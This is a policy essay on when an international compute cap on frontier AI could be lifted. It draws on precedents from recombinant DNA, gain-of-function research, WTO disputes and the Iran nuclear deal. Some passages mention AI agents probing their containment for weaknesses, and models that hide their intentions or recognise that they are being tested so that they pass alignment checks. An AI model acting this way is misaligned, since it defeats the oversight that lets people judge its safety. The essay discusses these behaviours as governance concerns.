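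A follower can also catch up by training on a rival's outputs, which is known as distillation. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies have gained a lot this way, though several of those companies deny it. Distillation shortens the lag without showing that the follower could reach the same level alone. Incumbents can also lengthen the lag again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months, from between three and six, as Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation and the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. A government that wanted to postpone lifting restrictions could tighten its chip rules.

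The choice of benchmark is the easiest part of a capability-spread trigger to manipulate, because the gap between models varies from test to test. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest. On an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on one hacking benchmark and trailed both on another.

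Private tests are harder to prepare for than public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly.

A trend on one benchmark is also unreliable. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and projected that the gap would close on December 3. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. In November, that model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis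 index, against 65 for the best public model, though the company had just changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which prevents one kind of cherry-picking. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so China would have little reason to accept its findings. A joint body could draw tests at random from a secret pool contributed by both governments and require developers to submit unreleased models. That would deal with selective benchmarks and withheld releases, but incumbents could still widen the gap through their chip policy.

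## Writing a condition before the science exists

Governments can count models and countries without knowing whether more capable AI is safe. If they want a lift condition that covers safety, they need a science of AI safety, which is still at an early stage. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay from an online debate in 2023, argues for international limits on dangerous AI but supports none of the pause proposals then on offer, partly because nobody had clear criteria. A sceptic could go further and argue that nobody can write such criteria yet:

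1. A measurable condition needs a validated indicator of safety, meaning a quantity that people have good reason to think tracks the danger.
2. To validate an indicator, researchers need a theory of why it tracks the danger, or a record of it doing so on relevant systems.
3. For systems beyond today's frontier they have neither, and a ban on building those systems prevents them from compiling a record.
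4. Any condition written now will therefore be vague or unreliable.

Indicators need validation because an indicator can improve while the outcome it is supposed to predict gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A training method could similarly mislead governments by raising a model's alignment score without making the model safer.

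### How well the premises hold

Not every measurable condition needs an indicator of safety. Governments can measure elapsed time or how often inspectors catch violations, though the sceptic can reply that neither shows the danger has passed. Containment is a better example, because scientists can work on something without knowing how dangerous it is if they can stop it from escaping. They would then need an indicator of how well the barrier works, and they can test barriers today. But a barrier that holds bacteria may not hold an AI system that looks for weaknesses in it, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Researchers would also have to validate the barrier against more capable systems.

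Validation seems to require a theory or a record, but much depends on which systems count as relevant. If an indicator has worked on models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, that is some evidence about models trained with 10^25. The sceptic can reply that results may not carry over even to a close successor, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than the version before it. That case shows that developers need to check their predictions, but it doesn't rule out an indicator that passes the check.

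The claim that a restriction prevents a record is weak for the next step but strong for superintelligence. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, researchers could still study the larger models that already exist, and governments could exempt particular experiments. But nobody can study a superintelligence without building one. Biologists once faced the same difficulty. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the molecular biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the real risk of an experiment without taking "a minimum of risk". In biology that minimum could be one dish of weakened bacteria, but there may be no equally small experiment with a superintelligence.

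The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds for a single condition that would end every limit, including the ban on superintelligence, but not for a condition that would raise the cap tenfold. The latter can be precise and at least moderately reliable, because researchers can test it on systems much like the ones it would permit.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In 1974, biologists wrote a condition for lifting a restriction before they had the science. They had learned to move genes between species by inserting recombinant DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared they might accidentally start an epidemic. That July, a committee chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the deferral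 would last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards, or until "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

The word "or" allowed scientists to resume before they understood the hazards. Seven months later, about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and recommended going ahead with most experiments, using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. They had better containment plans than in 1974 but hardly any new evidence about the danger.

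The table combines Talbot's account with the dates from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. NIH is the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research. K-12 is a laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

| Date | What changed | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg's committee asked scientists to defer certain experiments | Conjectured hazards |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar meeting recommended resuming most of them | Containment methods |
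| June 1976 | NIH issued guidelines for research it funded, with a list of banned experiments | A committee's ranking of conjectured hazards |
| December 1978 | NIH lowered containment levels, exempted some experiments and added a revision procedure | Expert consensus on K-12, and no known accidents |
| 1980 to 1981 | NIH lowered the levels again, then exempted work with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used | Partly NIH's risk experiments |
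| April 1982 | NIH simplified the guidelines but kept them mandatory for institutions it funded | A committee vote of 17 to 3 |

The 1976 guidelines set precise requirements even though nobody knew the risk. They defined four levels of laboratory security, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. They also defined grades of weakened bacteria, which needed nutrients rarely found in nature and were sensitive to sunlight and bile. In the middle grade, no more than about 1 cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. NIH could check that number, because scientists had to submit survival data before it approved a strain, but the committee was guessing when it assigned experiments to security levels. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the NIH director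 at the time, describes the committee as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

Fredrickson writes that the NIH guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. In June 1977 such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, which stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

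The restriction also slowed the research that could have justified lifting it. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, wanted to put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and see whether the bacteria infected mice. They needed the highest level of containment, and opponents sued to stop them, but a court refused an injunction in March 1978. They published their first results in March 1979, two months after the looser guidelines took effect. Bacteria carrying single copies of the viral DNA had not infected the mice. Fredrickson later wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The sceptic is right that a restriction can obstruct the evidence needed to end it, though here the delay was a year or two.

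The moratorium ended in 1975 because of containment and an agreed procedure, while scientific evidence played a larger part in the loosening of restrictions after 1978. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that NIH relaxed containment for *E. coli* after experiments had produced no harmful effects. By 1983, according to Talbot, laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without a demonstrated hazard. Assuming any accident would have been noticed, three million harmless clones would put the accident rate below about one in a million per clone. Frontier AI has no comparable record because developers train few models and each differs from the last.

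Nobody specified how much evidence would count as "better evaluated". This did little harm because scientists trusted one another to judge it, and NIH could make the final decision alone. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) sees Asilomar's legacy in this model of self-regulation, not in its particular rules. One obvious weakness of the model was that many of the people judging the risk wanted to do the experiments. NIH partly corrected this in 1978 by adding more members from outside biology to its committee. In 1982 the committee kept the guidelines mandatory, although David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organizers, had proposed a voluntary code. The US and Chinese governments would have neither the same trust in each other nor a single agency to decide for them.

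Keeping the restrictions longer than necessary caused little delay in this case. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2025

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes could make them more dangerous, for instance by helping them spread between mammals. In October 2014, after incidents with anthrax, bird flu and smallpox at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for such gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It would lift the pause after it had held a public deliberation and adopted a new policy. This was a process condition, so officials could meet it without finding that the research was safe.

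They commissioned a scientific assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which compared the risks of different experiments but reported that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would infect people. An advisory board then recommended extra review for a small group of the most worrying experiments. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing those experiments before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

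Adopting a review procedure met the condition, but the scientific question remained open. Under the framework, reviewers had to judge for each project whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. This is reasonable when risks vary between experiments, but it depends heavily on which projects reach the reviewers. In its first several years, the framework's committee saw only a handful of projects.

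The settlement lasted until May 5, 2025, when Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, a day before another new oversight policy was due to take effect. The suspension would last at least until the White House science office replaced the oversight policy, which it had 120 days to do. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including tuberculosis studies that some of its staff reportedly thought the order didn't cover. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Researchers could do nothing to meet the condition for lifting the suspension, because only the government could write the replacement policy.

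Both pauses had conditions that anyone could check, but neither required a measurement of risk. The same would be true of a treaty that raised its compute cap once governments had adopted a review system. The system would also need to work, and a later government could reject it even if it did.

### Ways to proceed without a theory

Process conditions are the easiest to write. Besides review systems, Finke suggests requiring each country to submit a report on how it would handle advanced AI at home and abroad. Inspectors could confirm that the report existed, but a country could submit one without having a workable plan. Process conditions are more useful when they require people to produce evidence, as when NIH required scientists to submit survival data for each strain.

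Governments could instead list problems for researchers to solve. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematics questions with a million-dollar prize for each answer. An expert council would decide whether a solution was good enough, which is a narrower task than estimating the chance of human extinction. The list would give researchers a target and make it harder for a government to invent new demands later. But a problem such as "detect whether a model is hiding its goals" has no agreed formal statement, unlike problems in mathematics. The list could also omit the problem that turns out to matter most. The recombinant DNA rules were weakest on infection because infection experts had too little part in writing them, and a list written only by AI researchers might have similar gaps.

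Provisional thresholds are numbers that the parties expect to be wrong and agree in advance to revise. NIH adopted a good revision procedure in December 1978. Anyone could propose a change, NIH published it at least 30 days before a public meeting, its committee voted, and a named official decided. Under this procedure, NIH amended its guidelines about every three months. A treaty body could hardly move that fast if two rival governments had to approve each change, but even one scheduled review a year would avoid the freeze of 1976 to 1978. Provisional thresholds work well with loosening the cap in stages, because each stage gives the reviewers new evidence.

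Governments can also sign an agreement now and leave the hardest part for a later text. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised to study the ozone layer and cooperate on protecting it, but accepted no binding limits on the chemicals that damage it. They agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The protocol requires its members to reassess those limits at least every four years with advice from expert panels, and in 1990 the members replaced a planned 50 percent cut in the main chemicals with a full phase-out.

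Finke adapts this model by proposing that the parties impose restrictions at once and defer the conditions for lifting them. Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to do research before restricting anything, but AI develops much faster. Living under the restrictions would also show how they affect safety research, which could help negotiators write better conditions.

The ozone negotiators knew what to measure, though they were unsure how bad the damage would be. Chemists had explained in 1974 how the chemicals could destroy ozone, and scientists could measure the ozone layer with instruments on the ground and in orbit. AI negotiators do not yet know what to measure, so they would be deferring the choice of indicator as well as the threshold, and five years of research might not produce an indicator.

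### Finke's recommendation

Finke's full recommendation combines deferral with a time limit:

- The agreement lasts five years, and its members set up a new organization at the start.
- The organization proposes the conditions for relaxing the restrictions and later determines whether they hold.
- The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
- The members have to accept the conditions. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.
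- A member may withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

A good argument for this design is that it would let governments that disagree about the danger sign without first settling what would count as safety. The organization would also have time to hire scientists, run experiments and use what they learned. Finke wants the members to approve the conditions because an organization acting alone might set them too loosely or too strictly. Precedent also supports the design, since none of the treaties Finke surveys, on subjects from warships to climate change, specifies a finding that would end the whole treaty.

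The main weakness is that a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse to extend the agreement and wait for it to end after five years. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough, which would stop a small country from blocking the conditions. This change wouldn't help if the United States or China refused, since any such group would have to include both.

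The two extra years would achieve little unless the members also restricted research or lowered the cap. With methods improving threefold a year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would after seven years allow as much as about 2 × 10^27 FLOP would today. Finke doesn't say whether there could be a second extension.

The withdrawal clause makes the agreement easier to sign but also easier to abandon. Its four-month notice period is shorter than those in about 70 percent of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. Finke matched the period to the fastest construction of a frontier data center, in case an outsider tried to catch up. If no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out. A member could also use the clause to escape conditions it disliked, unless the text limited "extraordinary events" to progress by outsiders.

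Two changes would make the plan stronger. The organization could publish draft conditions after two years, so that governments would discover their disagreements with three years left to resolve them. The restrictions could also continue for the two extra years unless members voted to end them, so that a government could not end them just by stalling. The second change would make it more likely that the restrictions would stay in place unnecessarily, but only for a limited time.

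### Fears of a long pause and a short one

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He doubted that developers required to prove a system safe could do so even within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions under close examination. He also expected a pause to become harder to end over time, because governments would hesitate to lift it when they foresaw the resulting jump in capability.

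Barnett's examples only partly support him. He cites Germany, which ordered a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later closed all of them. But Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only months before the accident, so the moratorium returned the country to an older plan. Barnett also counts the moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 gain-of-function pause among those that governments or scientists lifted quickly. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years, and a similar one followed in 2025.

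Barnett's other objection is that a long pause could require a global police state. He infers from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with only about 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty. As chips got cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to prevent such training. The estimate is speculative, but Scher and colleagues share part of the concern. They warn that without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

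Scher and colleagues still worry more about a pause that is too short, so they would prepare for one that lasts decades. They add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. A government that planned for five years and then needed twenty would have to negotiate the other fifteen while developers were preparing to resume. The case for preparing this way is persuasive, because it's easier to end a working system of inspections early than to build one late. But such preparation does less to address Barnett's worry, since leaders who can't recognize a solution to alignment won't know when to end the pause early.

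Better evidence would reduce both dangers, so governments should plan how to collect it when they impose the restriction. NIH's risk experiment came late partly because the guidelines that made it difficult included no plan for it. A treaty could reserve a fixed amount of computing power above the cap for safety experiments that American and Chinese scientists run together, on a schedule published in advance. Without these experiments, the governments could reach the fifth year knowing little more about safety than when they signed. The experiments might also teach both countries how to build more capable systems, so inspectors would have to guard the results and the models.

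## Who has to prove what

American and Chinese scientists could run years of joint experiments and still not know whether a higher compute cap is safe. The outcome would then depend on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and the duty to produce evidence is the obligation to supply it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who claims self-defense usually still has to produce some evidence of it.

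Under a "restricted until shown safe" rule, the cap stays until somebody shows that a higher one is safe, while under a "free again unless shown dangerous" rule, it ends unless somebody shows that ending it is dangerous. American law applies the first rule to new medicines, which a company must show are safe and effective before selling them, and the second to dietary supplements, which the government must show are unsafe before taking them off the market. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows the first rule, since the limits stay unless the United States and China both agree to change them. Finke's five-year agreement is closer to the second, because it ends unless the members agree on conditions or an extension.

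### When the burden decides the outcome

Suppose lifting a restriction brings a benefit b, but causes a loss L with probability p. The expected gain is b − pL, so governments should lift the restriction when

p < b/L

If keeping the restriction has dangers of its own, such as secret projects, p should be the additional risk from lifting it.

Suppose a higher cap would bring benefits worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world economic output. Then b/L is 0.5 percent. Suppose also that all the tests show only that p is between 0.1 and 2 percent.

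| Rule | What somebody must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted until shown safe | p is below 0.5 percent | It could be 2 percent, so the cap stays |
| Free again unless shown dangerous | p is above 0.5 percent | It could be 0.1 percent, so the cap rises |

The two rules give opposite results on the same evidence. If the tests had narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.4 percent, the cap would rise under both.

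A government acting alone could avoid the problem by using its average estimate of p, but two governments may have different averages. If the American average were 0.3 percent and the Chinese average 1 percent, then under the formula the United States should lift the restriction and China should keep it.

A higher standard of proof widens the range of failure rates that test results can't rule out. Suppose developers must show that their containment fails in fewer than 0.5 percent of escape attempts, and it holds in all 400 tests. At 95 percent confidence, inspectors can say only that the failure rate is below 0.75 percent, so the developers haven't met the condition. If the standard were 80 percent confidence, the bound would be 0.4 percent and they would have met it.

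### Why those who want to resume might have the burden

The main argument is that a catastrophe can't be undone, while a restriction can be lifted later. L already includes the size of the loss, but the formula compares lifting the restriction now with never lifting it, so it leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence.

Suppose governments think there is a 90 percent chance that p is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 2 percent. The average is 0.29 percent, so under the formula they should lift the restriction, for an expected gain of $210 billion. But suppose a year of tests would reveal the true value and the delay would cost $25 billion. By waiting and lifting the restriction only if p turned out to be low, governments could expect to gain about $338 billion. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than about $167 billion. If nobody runs the tests, governments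 lose a year's benefits and learn nothing, so the argument for caution depends on somebody looking for evidence.

The other argument for making developers prove safety is that they control the evidence. They have the models, the training records and the reports of what went wrong. If critics had to prove danger instead, developers could win by withholding those records. Critics might also be unable to prove danger until a catastrophe happened.

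Whichever side has the burden of proof, the other side benefits when the evidence stays unclear. Under a "restricted until shown safe" rule, a government that wants to keep the restrictions could obstruct tests. A treaty could discourage this by letting reviewers assume that withheld evidence would have weakened the case of the side that withheld it.

### The objections

A treaty could require a developer to make a safety case showing that one planned training run keeps the risk below an agreed limit. Critics of this allocation object that nobody can prove a negative, but the developer would not have to show that AI will never cause a catastrophe, which no developer could do. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* has a similar rule for food. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept an exporting country's safety rules,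 even if they differ from its own, when the exporter shows that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection and allows inspections and tests.

The small risks allowed under narrow claims can add up to a large one. If each of 100 training runs independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5 percent. The treaty would also need to limit the total risk. Barnett's worry that an AI might hide its intentions also applies to narrow claims.

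Delay also leads to avoidable deaths and lost economic growth, which belong in b. If they doubled b to $1 trillion in the example, b/L would rise to 1 percent, and the evidence would still not settle the question. Using them again as a reason to shift the burden of proof would count them twice, but they are a good reason to limit how long governments may wait for evidence.

Latecomers' more specific complaint is that even a wealthy one might have no large models to test under the cap, while incumbents could test the ones they already have. Incumbents could give a joint laboratory access to those models, and members could pay for the tests from the same common fund as inspections. Any member could then rely on the results. Shared funding also solves the problem that each developer would prefer a rival to pay for evidence that benefits them all. So developers can bear the burden of proof without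 producing all the evidence themselves.

### Provisional restrictions in trade law

WTO members normally need scientific evidence to restrict food imports on health grounds. Article 5.7 of the same agreement lets them act provisionally when they don't have enough. In the WTO's *United States* (2008), a ruling about beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body lists four conditions:

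- The scientific evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment.
- The government bases its measure on the information available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government must meet the first two requirements to adopt a restriction and the last two to keep it. Scientific controversy alone doesn't make the evidence insufficient. Neither does the possibility of more research, which always exists. There must also be some evidence of a risk. The Appellate Body describes insufficiency as "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one". A government should be able to say what information is missing and how it will look for it, but it doesn't have to guarantee an answer. How long it is allowed to take depends on how hard the information is to get.

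This would be a useful model for a compute cap. Governments could keep the cap while they couldn't assess the risk of a higher one, but they would have to publish a list of the missing evidence and pay for the research. Lang (2008), a legal scholar, warns that the consequences of failing to seek information or review the measure are uncertain under Article 5.7. An AI treaty could say that if the agreed tests haven't begun within a year, the burden of proof shifts to those who want to keep the cap. It would need an exception for delays caused by a government that wants the cap lifted, because that government could otherwise obstruct the tests to shift the burden.

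The WTO agreement also directs members to take account of developing countries' difficulty in obtaining the additional information. This helps those countries defend their own restrictions, but latecomers in AI would more often need help showing that a restriction should end.

### Europe's halt to biotech approvals

In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified products. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes this as a political decision to wait until governments had agreed on a more rigorous system. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the WTO, where a panel found in September 2006 that it had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The European Communities, which represented the European Union in the case, had denied that there was a halt.

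The panel treated the halt as a procedural decision to delay approvals, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The requirement for a risk assessment therefore didn't apply, and the panel didn't decide whether the scientific evidence justified a halt. Europe lost because it had broken a separate duty to complete its approval procedures without undue delay. IISD, a sustainable development research institute, counts 24 affected products. Europe could still require companies to get approval before selling a product, but it couldn't put off the decision indefinitely.

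The ruling did not outlaw all moratoria. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing on the panel's interim report, notes that some might be justifiable. The panel also recommended no action on the general halt, because Europe had approved a relevant product after the case began.

A government with a veto over a compute cap could use the same tactic by never answering a request to raise it, so the treaty should set a deadline for answering. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, generally allows 270 days for an import decision, but the importing country can extend this by asking for more information. An AI treaty would need to limit such extensions, since a government could otherwise keep asking questions to delay its answer.

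The panel also ruled against several European countries that had banned products already approved by European regulators. These countries hadn't based their bans on a risk assessment, and they couldn't rely on Article 5.7 because the available evidence was sufficient for one. By the same reasoning, a government would have trouble claiming that nobody could assess a training run once its own experts had adequately assessed it.

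Europe had also invoked the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Europe argued that the principle had become a general rule of international law. The United States replied that the principle had no single agreed formulation. The WTO panel in *European Communities* (2006) declined to settle the matter. The Rio version supports acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't specify who must prove what before a restriction ends. Negotiators who want developers to bear the burden of proof should write that into the treaty.

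### The hormones ruling

Peck recounts how the United States and Canada challenged Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. They won in 1998 because Europe had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment, and they later imposed trade sanctions. In 2003 a new European law made the ban provisional for five of the hormones, and Europe relied on Article 5.7 to justify it.

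A WTO panel rejected this justification. An international expert committee had already assessed the five hormones, so the panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the basic science into question. In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed that test as too strict. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether scientists can still assess the risk objectively.

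One dispute concerned a 1994 study that used a method about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. It found that children had much less natural estrogen before puberty than scientists had thought, so a small extra amount from meat might matter more. The panel gave the study little weight because nobody had validated the method and it covered only a hormone outside the provisional ban. But some of the panel's scientific advisers thought the older data were now insufficient. Even an adviser who doubted the exact figures accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had believed. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel should have looked further into what the findings meant for the five hormones under the provisional ban.

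This test seems appropriate for AI, where one experiment could undermine an earlier finding of safety. If a model passed its alignment tests but was later found to have recognized that it was being tested, governments would have good reason to restore a restriction, even without a new theory of alignment. The test could also let a government cite one doubtful study after another to justify restrictions. Requiring the government to identify the resulting gap in the evidence, and to help fill it, would limit this.

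The Appellate Body also held, contrary to the panel, that whether evidence is sufficient can depend on how much protection a government wants. A government that wants more protection may need different research, but its assessment must still be rigorous and objective. Similarly, under the b/L rule, evidence that p is below 1 percent is enough for a government whose threshold is 2 percent but not for one whose threshold is 0.1 percent.

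The United States and Canada could keep their sanctions only until Europe removed the illegal measure, so the sanctions were a restriction with a lift condition. Europe said its 2003 law had removed the measure and asked for talks in November 2004, according to InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008). The Appellate Body found that the panel had misallocated the burden of proof, but held that Europe had to explain how the new law corrected the old faults, including which gaps in the evidence had prevented a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether the new ban was justified. The sanctions could continue because Europe had not established that it had removed the illegal measure. WTO (2008) reported that Europe welcomed the ruling's treatment of scientific uncertainty but was disappointed about the sanctions.

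The case took almost four years from the request for talks to the ruling. If AI training methods improve threefold a year, developers under a fixed compute cap could use 81 times as much effective compute by the end of such a case. A treaty would therefore need judges who could rule within months, and neither the United States nor China could have the power to block them from serving. The Appellate Body lost its ability to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

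## Relaxing restrictions in stages

Under staged relaxation, a restriction loosens in several steps, each with its own condition. The alternative is to lift the whole restriction at once when a single condition is met. Governments have less to lose from a wrong or late ruling with staged relaxation, because each decision releases only part of the restriction. Finke expects a compute cap to rise in gradual steps until it is so high that the agreement has in effect ended.

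Raising the cap tenfold requires much less evidence than removing all limits, and the models it permits then provide evidence for the next decision. Researchers find out whether their predictions hold for models trained with the newest methods. Inspectors find out whether they can distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones, which they can't fully practice while all large runs are illegal. Governments learn whether developers follow safety rules when breaking them would be profitable.

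Scher and colleagues describe how governments could impose their proposed treaty in stages, beginning with transparency measures, because arms control has usually developed that way. They don't describe similar stages for loosening it. The rules on recombinant DNA loosened in steps, but a single agency controlled them. The best precedent for rival governments is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

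### The Iran agreement

Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Both the sanctions and the limits were to end in stages. In the agreement's preface, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the other parties wrote that they expected to "progressively" gain confidence that the program was peaceful.

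| Date | What was to change | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Most UN and EU nuclear sanctions end, and the US stops applying many of its own | Inspectors verify that Iran has scaled back its program |
| October 2023 ("Transition Day") | The EU lifts more sanctions, and the US government seeks to end others by law | Eight years, or an earlier finding that all of Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use |
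| July 2024 | Iran may test up to 30 centrifuges of two advanced types | Date |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231 and the remaining EU nuclear sanctions end | Date, unless UN sanctions have returned |
| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 basic centrifuges ends | Date |
| January 2031 | The limits on uranium enrichment (3.67 percent) and stocks (300 kg) end | Date |
| January 2036 and 2041 | Monitoring of centrifuge parts ends, then monitoring of uranium mines | Date |

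Only the first step required a finding, which the IAEA's inspectors made on January 16, 2016. According to *Annex V*, the implementation plan on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), an IAEA finding could bring Transition Day forward, but without one it would still arrive on its scheduled date. A better feature of the schedule was that monitoring would outlast the limits, with inspectors still watching the uranium mines ten years after the limits on how much Iran could enrich had ended.

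The agreement also had a strong rule for restoring sanctions. Normally, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. Under the "snapback" in Resolution 2231, a party that believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments could notify the Council, which then had 30 days to vote to continue the relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, and Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop them.

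The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began to breach the deal's limits in July 2019, according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, and stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021. On Transition Day, UN restrictions on Iran's missile program expired on schedule, but the EU kept its sanctions because of Iran's breaches, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*.

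Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On August 28, France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback, which started a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. A last attempt to extend the agreement by six months won only four of the Security Council's 15 votes, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and the sanctions returned in late September.

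Governments still disagree about whether those sanctions are in force. Resolution 2231 was to end on October 18, 2025, unless somebody used the snapback first. China, Russia and Iran say the resolution ended on that date because the snapback was invalid. In letters summarized in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), they argue that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not properly completed the agreement's dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they followed the resolution exactly. The Council's permanent members were still divided in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

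The snapback was also easier to trigger than to enforce. It revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council had to appoint the panel by consensus and never did. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on September 17.

### What the schedule did and didn't cause

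The United States left before any of the nuclear limits had expired, and Iran broke them years before they were due to end, so the deal didn't collapse because a stage came too early. In his withdrawal speech, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*, Trump did object to the schedule. He called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said that Iran could comply fully and still end up close to a bomb. But he also complained about Iran's missiles and its support for terrorism, which changing the dates would not have addressed.

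More seriously, only one side had a proportionate remedy. The snapback could restore UN sanctions on Iran. If the United States reimposed its own sanctions, Iran could complain to a joint commission, but its only real leverage was to stop keeping its commitments, as it had warned in the text. An AI treaty would have the same fault if incumbents could withdraw a latecomer's permission to train larger models without losing anything themselves.

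The schedule contributed to the later failures. The missile restrictions lapsed in 2023 while Iran was openly in breach, because their expiry depended on a date. The October 2025 deadline then forced the Europeans to use the snapback or lose it. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, but the two sides didn't agree. Resolution 2231 also gave nobody the power to rule on whether a snapback was valid, so there is no obvious way to settle the dispute over the end date.

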